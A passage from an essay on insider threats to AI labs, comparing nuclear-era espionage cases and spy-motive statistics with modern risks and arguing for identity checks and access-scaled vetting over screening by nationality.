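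Contracts can address the kind of reluctance to report bad news that FDO showed. A lab can require its vendors to name everyone who will have access, to ask before subcontracting and to report a suspected breach within a day or two. It can punish concealment more severely than the breach, so that a vendor has less to gain from burning the letter. It can also give the vendor's staff a direct line to its own security team, whereas Veerman had to ring a secretary at his employer's parent company. The lab then has to take the calls seriously, which UCN's staff failed to do with Zondag. The lab also cannot pass its responsibility on to the vendor. When URENCO's owners prepared to sell their shares, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) pointed out that the three governments would remain ultimately responsible for protecting its know-how.

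Audits are worth paying for if the auditors visit the site. At Los Alamos, the security plan for the vault omitted several devices, including the printer, and only someone in the room could have noticed the omissions. A small labeling firm may resent such visits. A large cloud company may refuse them, so the lab may have to accept an independent auditor's report and depend more on encryption.

Finally, access should expire unless somebody renews it. An earlier inspection at Los Alamos had found that more than 40 percent of a sample of 305 departing employees had not followed the exit procedures, so nobody could be sure that they had handed in their badges or lost their clearances. An automatic end date would end access even if nobody did the paperwork. It would not stop people from asking former colleagues for information, however. Khan kept asking URENCO's staff and contractors for centrifuge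 information after he had left for Pakistan, so a lab's vendors should warn their staff about such requests and tell them where to report them.

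## Judging why insiders betray secrets

A. Q. Khan volunteered his services to Pakistan, and stricter contracts would not have changed how he felt about India's bomb. A lab can limit what people take without knowing why they would take it, but it needs some idea of their motives to judge whom an adversary would approach and which worries or grievances it could settle before they lead to a theft. A lab that looked only for political believers, like the famous spies of the Manhattan Project, would probably overlook several other kinds of people with a reason to steal.

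### The volunteers of the 1940s

Klaus Fuchs joined the Communist Party to oppose the Nazis and came to Britain in 1933, according to CBS radio scripts from February 1950 collected in Downs's *1950. Klaus Fuchs Arrested in Britain* (2017). The Nazis jailed his brother and his father, a theology professor in Kiel, and his sister killed herself. When Fuchs began work on the British bomb project, he decided to inform the Soviet Union, which he believed was building a new world. He also thought the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other, according to a Stars and Stripes (1950) report from the hearing where a prosecutor read out his confession.

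Accounts differ on whether Fuchs volunteered or was recruited. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* reports that he volunteered in 1942. A Soviet intelligence document, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, says he was recruited in August 1941 on the recommendation of Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German communist. Both could be roughly right. If Fuchs offered himself to Kuczynski, who passed on his name, an intelligence officer would still have recorded a recruitment. Either way, nobody had to bribe him. He took £100 in 1946, which he called a symbolic payment to show his subservience to the cause. Soviet officers liked to pay even willing volunteers, because a spy who has accepted money finds it harder to stop or confess.

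In the extract from his confession that The National Archives published as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs said he had first meant only to tell the Russians that work on the atomic bomb was going on. They asked for details, and he gave them mainly his own results. At Los Alamos he told them the principle of the plutonium bomb, and he considered this the worst thing he had done. Later, at the British laboratory at Harwell, he began to withhold some information, and he passed information for the last time in early 1949. He attributed his doubts partly to the decency of people he had met there. But he said this to an investigator while hoping to keep his job. After his release from prison, he told Soviet intelligence officers that bourgeois ideas had misled him for a time.

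Ted Hall was 19 when he volunteered to spy for the Soviets, contacting them in New York in October 1944 while on leave from Los Alamos. His former roommate Saville Sax became his courier. Smithsonian Magazine traces Hall's politics to his family's hardship in the Depression and to the antisemitism that led his brother to advise him to drop the family name, Holtzberg. He had joined a Marxist club at Harvard. Soviet files record him saying at the time that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with "such a terrible thing", and that it should follow the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference.

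Half a century later, Hall described his motive differently. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, he wrote that he had worried about "an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2023) places him closer to Cold War strategists such as Henry Kissinger than to the Los Alamos scientists who tried to prevent an arms race, because Hall saw mutual deterrence as the only way forward. A person could share Hall's fear of a monopoly without being a communist. His upbringing explains even less, since his brother Edward became an Air Force missile engineer and received a medal (The Nation, *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*).

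Soviet intelligence could wait for such volunteers because communism had followers among educated people in many countries, and in 1944 the Soviet Union was an American ally. No government today has that kind of appeal among scientists abroad.

### Seventy years of American spies

The best statistics on motive come from a research center that the US Defense Department founded in 1986, after learning that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had betrayed its secrets for 20 years. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used the center's database of 209 American citizens. It includes people convicted of espionage or related crimes, and others against whom there was clear evidence but who fled, died or made a plea bargain. Researchers judged from press reports, biographies and published case histories whether each person had one motive or several, and which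 was the strongest. Herbig then compared three groups, divided by when they began spying.

| Only or strongest motive | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Grievance, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Pleasing a friend, relative or handler | 7% | 9% | 10% |
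| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills or recognition | 1% | 3% | 1% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States. The category covers both a communist and someone who wants to help a parent's homeland, so the study gives no separate figure for ideology. Fuchs and Hall would fit the category, but they began spying too early to be in the database, and Fuchs was not American.

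Most of the recent spies had more than one motive. Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people in the last group, or 55 percent, and divided loyalties for 45 percent. A wish to please someone was a motive for a third, a grievance for 30 percent, and recognition, which hardly appears in the table, for 27 percent. Herbig's summary gives a much lower figure for money, 28 percent, because that is a share of the 134 motives the researchers recorded rather than of the 67 people.

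Even a spy who wants money may want it as proof of success. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, said he did it for the money "because of what it said about me", which was that he was not a failure. A psychiatrist who interviewed three other spies concluded that fear of failure was usually behind the wish for money. Few spies got rich. Among recent spies whose payments are known, 68 percent received nothing, many of them because investigators stopped them first.

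One of Herbig's cases shows how several motives can combine without any talk of treason. Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer in New Orleans, collected information for a Chinese official. He befriended James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer whose consulting business had no clients, and paid him $800 to $1,500 each for "opinion papers". Fondren later returned to government work, and some of the papers then contained classified material. Kuo also cultivated Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who wanted a lucrative job after retirement, and offered him a part in a future defense company. Bergersen believed that his information was going to Taiwan. An AI researcher could receive a similar offer of consulting fees or a place in a new company, and might also be mistaken about who was getting the information.

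The ranking of motives is less stable than it looks in the table. In an earlier edition of the study, described by The Washington Times (2008), 17 of the 37 people who had begun spying since 1990 acted mainly from ideology or allegiance and only 10 for money. In the 2017 edition, the group who had begun since 1990 had grown to 67, and the two motives were almost equally common. That edition included cases that had since come to light, and by then Herbig was examining leaks to the press, breaches of export controls and economic espionage as well as traditional spying.

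For an AI lab, the larger problem is whom the study leaves out. It ends in 2015 and covers only Americans, most of whom had worked for the government or the armed forces and nearly all of whom were caught or exposed. Many people have both debts and grievances but steal nothing, and without a comparison group of honest employees, the study cannot show that a person with either is likely to spy.

The zeros for coercion are especially easy to misread. Herbig explains that communist governments in Eastern Europe lost the power to threaten relatives of people in the West, and that blackmail over homosexuality lost its force as attitudes changed. Neither change protects a foreign researcher whose parents still live under a government that wants something from the researcher's lab.

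### Recruitment in the open

A state can also get foreign know-how by offering scientists better jobs. State talent programs offer money, posts and facilities, and most of what they do is legal. China's Thousand Talents Program, founded in 2008, offered established scientists a personal payment of about $155,000 and a research subsidy of $465,000 to $775,000. A branch for people under 40 offered half the personal payment and a smaller subsidy. These figures come from Strider's *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), which counts more than 470 Chinese talent programs run by ministries, provinces, cities and institutions.

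Participants do not always have to move to China. A 2001 Chinese government document listed services that scholars could perform from abroad for pay, such as holding a part-time post in China, training people for Chinese employers or turning overseas research into products in China. Strider found that contracts with people still working abroad typically require them to host and train researchers from China, often without their employer's knowledge. Other researchers went to Los Alamos on Chinese government scholarships that required them to return to China.

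Strider, an American company, searched public sources, many of them in Chinese, for scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and later returned to China. It found at least 162 between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, 98 postdoctoral researchers and 49 visiting scholars. Of the 113 staff and postdoctoral researchers, 90 had joined a Chinese government talent program. Some later worked on hypersonic missiles, quieter submarines or warheads that penetrate deep into the ground, and at least seven had ties to the institute that develops China's nuclear weapons.

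Strider's report is good evidence that former Los Alamos scientists have helped China's military research, but not that 162 thefts took place. Strider says it does not suggest that anyone it names broke the law. Postdoctoral researchers and visitors, who made up nine-tenths of the total, had no access to the most sensitive work. Los Alamos says it gives foreign nationals a security clearance only if they first renounce their original citizenship or become dual citizens of the United States.

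The total of 162 is also hard to interpret, because Strider doesn't say how many Chinese scientists worked at Los Alamos and stayed in the West. The returns were spread over 35 years, an average of fewer than five a year. Not all of the scientists went straight from the laboratory to China. Zhao Yusheng, who had led research on warhead materials and held a high-level clearance, left for a university in Nevada in 2010 and joined the Thousand Talents Program in 2016. Returnees who joined talent programs were also probably easier to find than those who came home quietly, because the programs publicized their recruits, at least until 2018. The true share of returnees who joined such programs may therefore be lower than 90 in 113.

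Strider has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Greg Levesque, told Federal News Network that the company sells software to businesses and government agencies that want to protect their intellectual property. This is a reason to check its interpretations, although its main findings concern careers that others can look up. Levesque opposes a ban on Chinese scientists and wants the United States to do more to keep them.

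Other researchers have questioned assumptions behind this kind of work. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, challenges the assumption that a scientist's return is always a loss for the host country and a gain for China. A scientist who stays abroad may be more productive and can still help China. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found in 2019 that some of what officials had taken for theft was ordinary academic sharing. JASON also found enough confirmed cases of misconduct to warrant concern. Neither CSET nor JASON was responding to Strider or disputed its list of names.

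### Where recruitment ends and theft begins

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab gets an offer from a state-backed institute abroad. Discussing the offer is normally legal, and so is accepting it, subject to export controls and the researcher's contract. The new employer is entitled to the researcher's general skill, including judgment acquired at the old lab. If the researcher secretly takes a second salary before leaving, that is a conflict of interest and may be grounds for dismissal, but the lab has not yet lost any secrets. Theft begins when the researcher copies the training code or tells the institute about a method the lab keeps confidential, even if the institute advertised the job openly.

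Skill is hardest to distinguish from secrets when nobody copies a file. Strider describes a postdoctoral researcher, He Duanwei, who worked under Zhao at Los Alamos on extremely hard materials. In 2007, after returning to China, he filed a defense patent for a penetrating warhead. Strider thinks he probably used or replicated Los Alamos research. Strider may be right, but it gives no evidence that he took a document, and Zhao had described the promise of such materials in a laboratory publication three years earlier. A court would need to know which part of the patent was secret when He learned it.

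A lab can make its cases easier to judge by naming its most important secrets in advance and reminding departing staff which ones they may not use. It can also require everyone to declare outside jobs, grants and talent-program contracts, whichever country they come from. In 2019 the Department of Energy went further and began to bar its scientists from foreign talent programs. Publicity about the programs started to disappear from Chinese sources in 2018, so an employer that relies on public lists will miss many undeclared contracts.

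Linwei Ding copied Google's documents months before he applied to a talent program, so a lab that watched only for foreign recruiters would have started watching him too late.

### Vanunu and the whistleblower's case

Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, went to The Sunday Times because he had come to oppose Israel's secret nuclear weapons and thought the public should know about them. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him shortly before the newspaper published his account. A court later tried him behind closed doors.

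He gave his information to the public, and it deserved public debate because a democracy had built a nuclear arsenal without telling its voters. These are good reasons to call him a whistleblower. However, his photographs and descriptions also included details of how the plant made material for bombs, which voters did not need and other governments could use. A well-meant disclosure can do the same damage as spying if it includes details like these. An AI researcher who believes that a lab has hidden a dangerous test result can prove it with the result and a few internal messages. Publishing the weights or the training code would add little to the proof and could not be undone.

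Governments often reject the distinction between leaking secrets and selling them. Herbig's database includes leakers such as Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden alongside people who sold secrets to foreign services. A lab would be mistaken to treat the two alike, because a frightened employee who expects the same punishment for talking to a regulator as to a rival has less reason to choose the regulator.

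Hall's colleagues showed that someone with his fears could respond in other ways. Niels Bohr, who also feared a nuclear arms race, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to be open with the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. Bohr failed to persuade either leader, and Rotblat's departure did not slow the work, so someone in Hall's position might have concluded that only spying would have any effect. A reporting channel is more likely to prevent leaks if people have seen it change a decision.

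American law gives some protection to people who disclose secrets to the right recipient. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection does not cover giving the secret to a newspaper. It also does little for someone worried about a dangerous but legal experiment. California narrowed that gap in 2025 with SB 53, which protected certain safety staff at frontier developers when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

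Such channels work only if people believe that using them is safe. When OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, colleagues could easily have concluded that he had been fired for his memo about security. An independent investigator, with access to the board and a duty to report back to the employee, would make that conclusion less likely. No channel will satisfy someone who thinks the lab should not exist, but such a person can still resign, as Rotblat did.

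### Motives at an AI lab

National loyalty is the most obvious motive that AI insiders could share with nuclear spies, particularly Khan. People who act on it may not think of themselves as enemies of their employer. Ben-Ami Kadish, an American engineer who gave military documents to Israel, told a judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. An AI researcher could tell himself the same about sharing a method that might help hospitals or universities in his home country.

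The Manhattan Project had no equivalent of the researcher who takes secrets to a rival company or uses them to start one. Ding had his own company, and prosecutors say a job in Riyadh was waiting for Abdulrahman Alfozan. Both cases suggest that ambition deserves at least as much attention as ideology.

Someone who studied only the old cases would also miss another motive, the belief that AI models should be open to everyone. An insider with this belief doesn't need a foreign contact or a courier, and can publish the weights from a laptop. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. A year later the French company Mistral said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer had leaked one of its older models. As far as anyone knows, neither leak came from a lab's own staff, and nobody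 seems to have been paid. A lab that monitors only contacts with foreign officials would have no warning of such a leak.

A researcher alarmed about safety might become a whistleblower, or might do something closer to what Hall did. A researcher who feared that one company would soon control a decisive technology might pass its methods to a competitor to maintain a balance of power. Doing so could also speed up the race the researcher was worried about, but Hall's example suggests that an intelligent and sincere person can accept that risk.

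Pressure on relatives needs a different response, because an employee under threat may not want to help the people making it. The lab should promise that employees who report a threat will not lose their jobs for it, and should have someone ready to contact the authorities with their consent. If reporting a threat immediately suspends their careers, people will try to handle it alone.

Grievances are probably the easiest motive for an employer to address. A researcher may feel that a manager took credit for a discovery, or that the company broke a promise about how it would use its models. Handling such complaints fairly is worthwhile even if it never prevents a theft. It is also safer than treating every angry employee as a suspect, which would create new grievances.

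High pay helps mainly against bribery. If a thief expects to lose future earnings when caught, and cares about nothing else, a bribe has to be at least:

chance of detection × earnings lost

Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year, expects to stay for five years, and has a 20 percent chance of being caught if she sells secrets. Her expected loss of pay is $1 million, so that would be the smallest tempting bribe. For a contractor earning $60,000 a year, with the same expected stay and chance of being caught, it would be $60,000. Prison and disgrace would raise both figures, but the contractor would still be far cheaper to bribe. An engineer who has already decided to leave next week has almost no pay from the lab left to lose, so high pay protects least when people are deciding what to take with them.

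A salary also cannot change someone's convictions or protect their parents. It may not satisfy ambition either, since a researcher who is already rich may want to run a laboratory, and a talent program can offer one. The Thousand Talents Program's $155,000 personal award would be a small sum to many senior AI researchers, but the research money and the chance to be in charge could matter much more.

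## Vetting an international staff without profiling

A lab that worries about divided loyalties or pressure on relatives may be tempted to judge people by where they come from. Government vetting has gone wrong in two opposite ways. British and American officials let in a spy whose politics were on file, and American officials later ended the careers of scientists without proof that they were spies. AI labs could easily make the second mistake because so many of their researchers come from abroad.

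### How Fuchs passed

British officials had several warnings that Klaus Fuchs was a communist. The German consul in Bristol told the local police in 1934, and an informant among German refugees told MI5, the British security service, much the same in 1941. MI5 gave the consul's report little weight because it came from the Nazis. By 1941 the atomic project badly needed theoretical physicists, and officials were mainly worried about Germany, which Fuchs was very unlikely to help. They let him start work on the project that year, and he became a British citizen in 1942.

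When Fuchs joined the British group bound for the United States in late 1943, General Groves accepted an assurance that Britain had cleared the group's members and did not have them investigated again. After the war MI5 opened Fuchs's mail for a time, found nothing and let him stay at Harwell.

A ban on everyone born in Germany would have kept Fuchs out. It would also have kept out Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Rudolf Peierls, who with the Austrian-born Otto Frisch had worked out in 1940 that a uranium bomb could be small enough to carry in an airplane. It would not have kept out Ted Hall, David Greenglass or George Koval, who were all born in the United States. Koval had spent most of the 1930s in the Soviet Union, so checking where he had lived and worked would have been far more useful than checking where he was born.

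Clearing Fuchs for ordinary research in 1941 was defensible, since many honest refugees from the Nazis had belonged to left-wing groups. The worse mistake was letting that decision stand as his access grew. When he moved to Los Alamos in 1944, nobody reconsidered whether the old reports about him mattered.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Army security officers objected to Robert Oppenheimer in 1943 because of his communist friends and relatives. Groves overruled them, since he thought Oppenheimer essential to the project. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons program, reviewed much the same file and cleared him again. In November 1953 a former congressional aide named William Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent, and the commission then suspended his clearance.

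After a hearing in April and May 1954, a three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, yet voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority objected to his associations, his lack of candor and his attitude to the hydrogen bomb, which he had advised against building. The commissioners upheld the decision four to one on June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

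The board did have one serious reason for concern. In 1943 Oppenheimer had lied to Army officers, to protect a friend, about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union. But officials had known about the lie for years. The procedure was also unfair, because the FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the commission withheld from them documents that its own lawyer used in cross-examination. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, citing the flawed process.

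The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had quarreled with Oppenheimer over policy for years. A similar quarrel could easily arise at an AI lab. A researcher who argues against releasing a model may have old friends at a rival company and an imperfect record of following the rules. If the executive who wants to release the model also decides who keeps access, the lab cannot be sure it is removing people for security reasons.

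### The case against Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee was born in Taiwan, became an American citizen in 1974 and worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos. In 1995 American intelligence obtained a Chinese document with accurate details of the W88, a compact American warhead, and the Energy Department began to look for the source. Its written plan proposed starting with staff of Chinese heritage, on the theory that China preferred to recruit them. In May 1996 the department sent the FBI a report naming Lee as the chief suspect, although many military offices and contractors outside Los Alamos also had some of the same information.

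The FBI investigated Lee for almost three years without searching his office computer, because nobody had told the agents that he had signed a form allowing it. In March 1999 The New York Times reported that the government suspected a Los Alamos scientist, and the laboratory dismissed Lee two days later. Agents discovered only after his dismissal that he had copied large amounts of weapons code to an unclassified network and to portable tapes, mostly in 1993 and 1994. They had overlooked this real breach because they were concentrating on the W88.

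In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling classified information, many of which carried a possible life sentence. It did not charge him with giving anything to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case for holding him weakened in August 2000, when an FBI agent admitted that some of his testimony about Lee's deceptiveness had been wrong.

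On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information. Judge James Parker, who had earlier refused him bail, sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and apologized for "the unfair manner you were held in custody". In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee more than $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks about him.

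A Justice Department team under the prosecutor Randy Bellows found that the Energy Department had settled on Lee as a suspect too early and misled the FBI about the strength of its evidence, but that racial bias had not driven that choice. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, disagreed, saying in a sworn statement that Lee's ethnicity was a major factor and that colleagues with similar access and travel had escaped scrutiny.

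Both could be partly right. Investigators who bear no ill will toward an ethnic group can still produce a biased result if they begin with that group, since the first plausible suspect they find will come from it. An AI lab that learns of a leak can avoid this by listing everyone who had the information before it considers anyone's background. It should also keep investigating at least one other explanation until the evidence rules it out.

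### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program to prosecute economic espionage and other threats from China. Some of its cases were serious. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology, and he received 20 years in prison. But in many later cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from universities and grant agencies, without alleging that they had stolen anything.

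Prosecutions under the Justice Department's China Initiative often failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2022. They did win a conviction against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who had lied about his part in a Chinese talent program. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, and nearly 90 percent of all defendants were of Chinese heritage. The low conviction rate overstates the failures, because some defendants were in China, where American courts could not reach them, and other cases were still pending.

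The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed it, said he had found no bias in prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

That perception had measurable effects. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in late 2021 and early 2022. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, though worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. A related Stanford analysis found that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 percent after the program began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better jobs in China must account for some of that increase.

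The program does not seem to have formally returned under its old name, although members of the House of Representatives have tried to revive it, and scrutiny of researchers' ties to China has continued by other means. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan to use AI to check the professors it funds. Experts warned that the software might misinterpret research partnerships and so miss real espionage unless people made the final judgment. An AI lab would have the same problem if it let a model decide which employees look suspicious.

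### Who works at AI labs

No leading lab publishes the nationalities of its staff, so every figure is an estimate. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at frontier labs were born abroad and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at up to 70 percent, without explaining where the figure came from. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), CSET found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. None of these figures measures the share who are foreign citizens, which must be lower because many immigrants naturalize.

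Another common estimate is that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites it to suggest that background checks might be impossible for much of the staff a national AI project would want. But the estimate is based on where researchers took their undergraduate degrees, which the Carnegie Endowment calls "a rough proxy for country of origin". It also covers researchers worldwide, many of whom have never worked in the United States.

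Newer data strengthen both the estimate and that objection. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the researchers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Over the same period, the share of China's graduates in this group who had stayed in China more than doubled, to about two-thirds. China's share of the world's AI researchers has therefore grown, but its share of American labs' staff has not grown as much.

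Most leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who were already in the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 of them who were at American institutions in 2019. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, while 10 had moved to China and three to other countries. Some of the 10 had done very influential work, so counting departures understates the loss.

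### What a ban would achieve

Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, of whom 600 share a nationality. Suppose also that 1 in 200 people inside the group is a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 outside it. The lab should then expect three spies in the group and 1.4 among the other 1,400 employees. If it excludes the whole group, it loses 597 honest people to remove three spies, and about a third of the spies remain:

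1.4 / (3 + 1.4) = 32%

Even this overstates the benefit, because the lab has to replace the people it lost, and its adversary can recruit elsewhere.

| After the ban | Spies expected | Share of the original 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 1.4 | 32% |
| 600 replacements from outside the group | 2.0 | 45% |
| The same, and the adversary doubles the spy rate among those left | 4.0 | 91% |

These rates are invented, and nobody knows whether any nationality at AI labs has a higher rate of spying than another. But even with the example's fivefold difference, an assumption that favors supporters of a ban, 99.5 percent of the group would not be spies.

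Some of the people a lab excludes will also go to work for its rivals. In 1950 American officials withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because they believed he had been a communist. Although nobody had shown that he was a spy, they restricted his movements for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile program.

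An excluded AI researcher would find it easier to continue the same work. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes ByteDance, Ant Group and other Chinese companies recruiting graduates of American universities at NeurIPS. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's study, told KrASIA that by 2025 China offered many chances to work at the forefront of AI that had been rare five or ten years earlier. The Federation of American Scientists points out that researchers denied government grants on security grounds still have their ideas and a reason to look for money elsewhere. Simon (2026) calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" and would limit restrictions to clearly defined sensitive fields.

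### Pressure on relatives

The main argument for giving some nationalities extra scrutiny is that their governments can threaten people within their reach. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that China's government starts with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's healthcare or career, and can go on to seize property, imprison relatives or intimidate people on American soil. It also pressures some American citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or money in China. An honest person's own record would not reveal this risk.

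Harris and Harris also repeat a former security executive's story about a power cut at a Berkeley dormitory. Chinese students there reportedly panicked because they would miss a scheduled check-in and feared their families would suffer for it. The story is secondhand and the executive is anonymous, so we cannot infer from it how common such control is. It is still plausible that some researchers are under pressure, and a lab would be foolish to ignore the possibility.

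People are vulnerable to this kind of pressure because of particular ties, such as a parent who depends on a state hospital. Ethnicity is a poor guide to who has such ties. An American of Chinese descent may have no relatives in China, while a colleague from Ohio may have a husband whose parents live in Shanghai. Harris and Harris's sources say that Chinese intelligence selects targets by ethnicity, and if they are right, ethnicity helps the lab predict whom China is likely to approach. But the Energy Department used the same premise to begin its search for the W88 leak. That premise justifies warning possible targets and offering them help, but not suspecting them. Suspicion would also make them less likely to report an approach.

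### Matching the checks to the job

Just Security recommends scaling vetting to the harm a person's access could do, as the government does for its own jobs. It proposes roughly three levels.

| Access | Checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Legal status and government lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking abilities | The above, plus a review of foreign travel, contacts and business ties |
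| Copying raw weights or disabling safeguards | The above, plus a detailed questionnaire, a review of finances and repeated vetting |

The top level should also include the people who plan the largest training runs, but it can still be small. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, told AI Frontiers that the strictest measures would affect only small groups working directly on frontier models. Someone who moves into one of those groups should have a new review, which Fuchs never had.

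Vetting at the middle level can turn into profiling without anyone intending it. American rules on arms exports treat regular travel to certain countries, or continuing contact with their nationals, as possible signs of risk. Almost everyone who grew up in such a country and still calls home would meet that description. It is better to ask about contact with officials, undisclosed payments, and relatives whom a government has threatened or could easily threaten. The lab should ask everyone at the same level the same questions, including people born in the United States.

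Such questions cover conduct seen in some of the known AI cases. Linwei Ding was running a company in China while he worked at Google, and a rule requiring staff to declare outside jobs would have forced him to disclose it or lie. A false answer that the lab can check is stronger evidence against an employee than nationality. Hall would have been harder to catch, because at 19 he had little past to examine and he contacted the Soviets only after he had joined Los Alamos.

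A lab can also test whether it applies the same standard to everyone. If over several years its investigators clear 49 of 50 suspects from one country but only 40 of 50 suspects from elsewhere, they have probably been opening cases against the first group on weaker evidence. Any one lab would have too few cases for a reliable comparison, so an outside reviewer should also read the files, including those of people who were never told they were investigated.

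### Applicants with false identities

Some applicants lie about who they are. Before its 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic reported in a securities filing, quoted by Constantin, that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups might pressure its employees.

The filing does not name a country, but North Korea is known for using this method. Its technology workers take remote jobs under stolen American identities, and accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them online. In 2024 the security-training firm KnowBe4 found that it had hired such a worker, who had passed four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the stolen identity belonged to a real person.

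Screening by nationality is worse than useless against applicants with false identities, because they choose identities that will pass, and staff who relax because a new engineer appears to be American are easier to fool. Identity checks are also much less divisive than questions about loyalty, because a lab can apply them to every new employee in the same way.

Anthropic's privacy notice for job applicants lists passports, visas and driver's licenses among the documents the company uses to verify identity. Documents alone don't prove identity if they are stolen. A lab should meet each new employee in person before giving access to anything valuable, and compare the person's face with both the documents and the recorded interviews. It should also call former employers on numbers it found itself. Sending the laptop only to an address the lab has verified would make the North Korean method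 even harder. Similar care would have exposed A. Q. Khan's false claim that his wife was Dutch.

### What export and discrimination law allow

American law requires labs to consider nationality in one situation. Under the deemed-export rule, an employer that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum. Defense and chip companies have handled the rule for decades by writing technology control plans, which set out who may see which material, how the company screens people and what it records.

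The law firm Buchalter (2026) advises employers to classify their technology first, then work out whether any foreign employee needs a license, and restrict access until they know. A lab that has not identified its controlled material may restrict people from work that requires no license. Each license application covers one person and takes time. The government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals to access technical data controlled under the arms-export rules, so Just Security expects that labs may have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests. Just Security would leave the rest of their access in place and have labs log their prompts to internal models and the outputs.

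The government briefly went much further on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered non-citizens on Anthropic's own staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The company understood that the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, an issue unrelated to theft by employees.

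The Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5 in a second letter on June 26 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Mayer Brown calls the legal theory behind the requirement novel, because the department had previously advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Just Security warns that another lab could receive a similar order. A lab that already knows who needs each model, and which of them are foreign persons, could at least apply for licenses quickly and keep the rest of its staff working.

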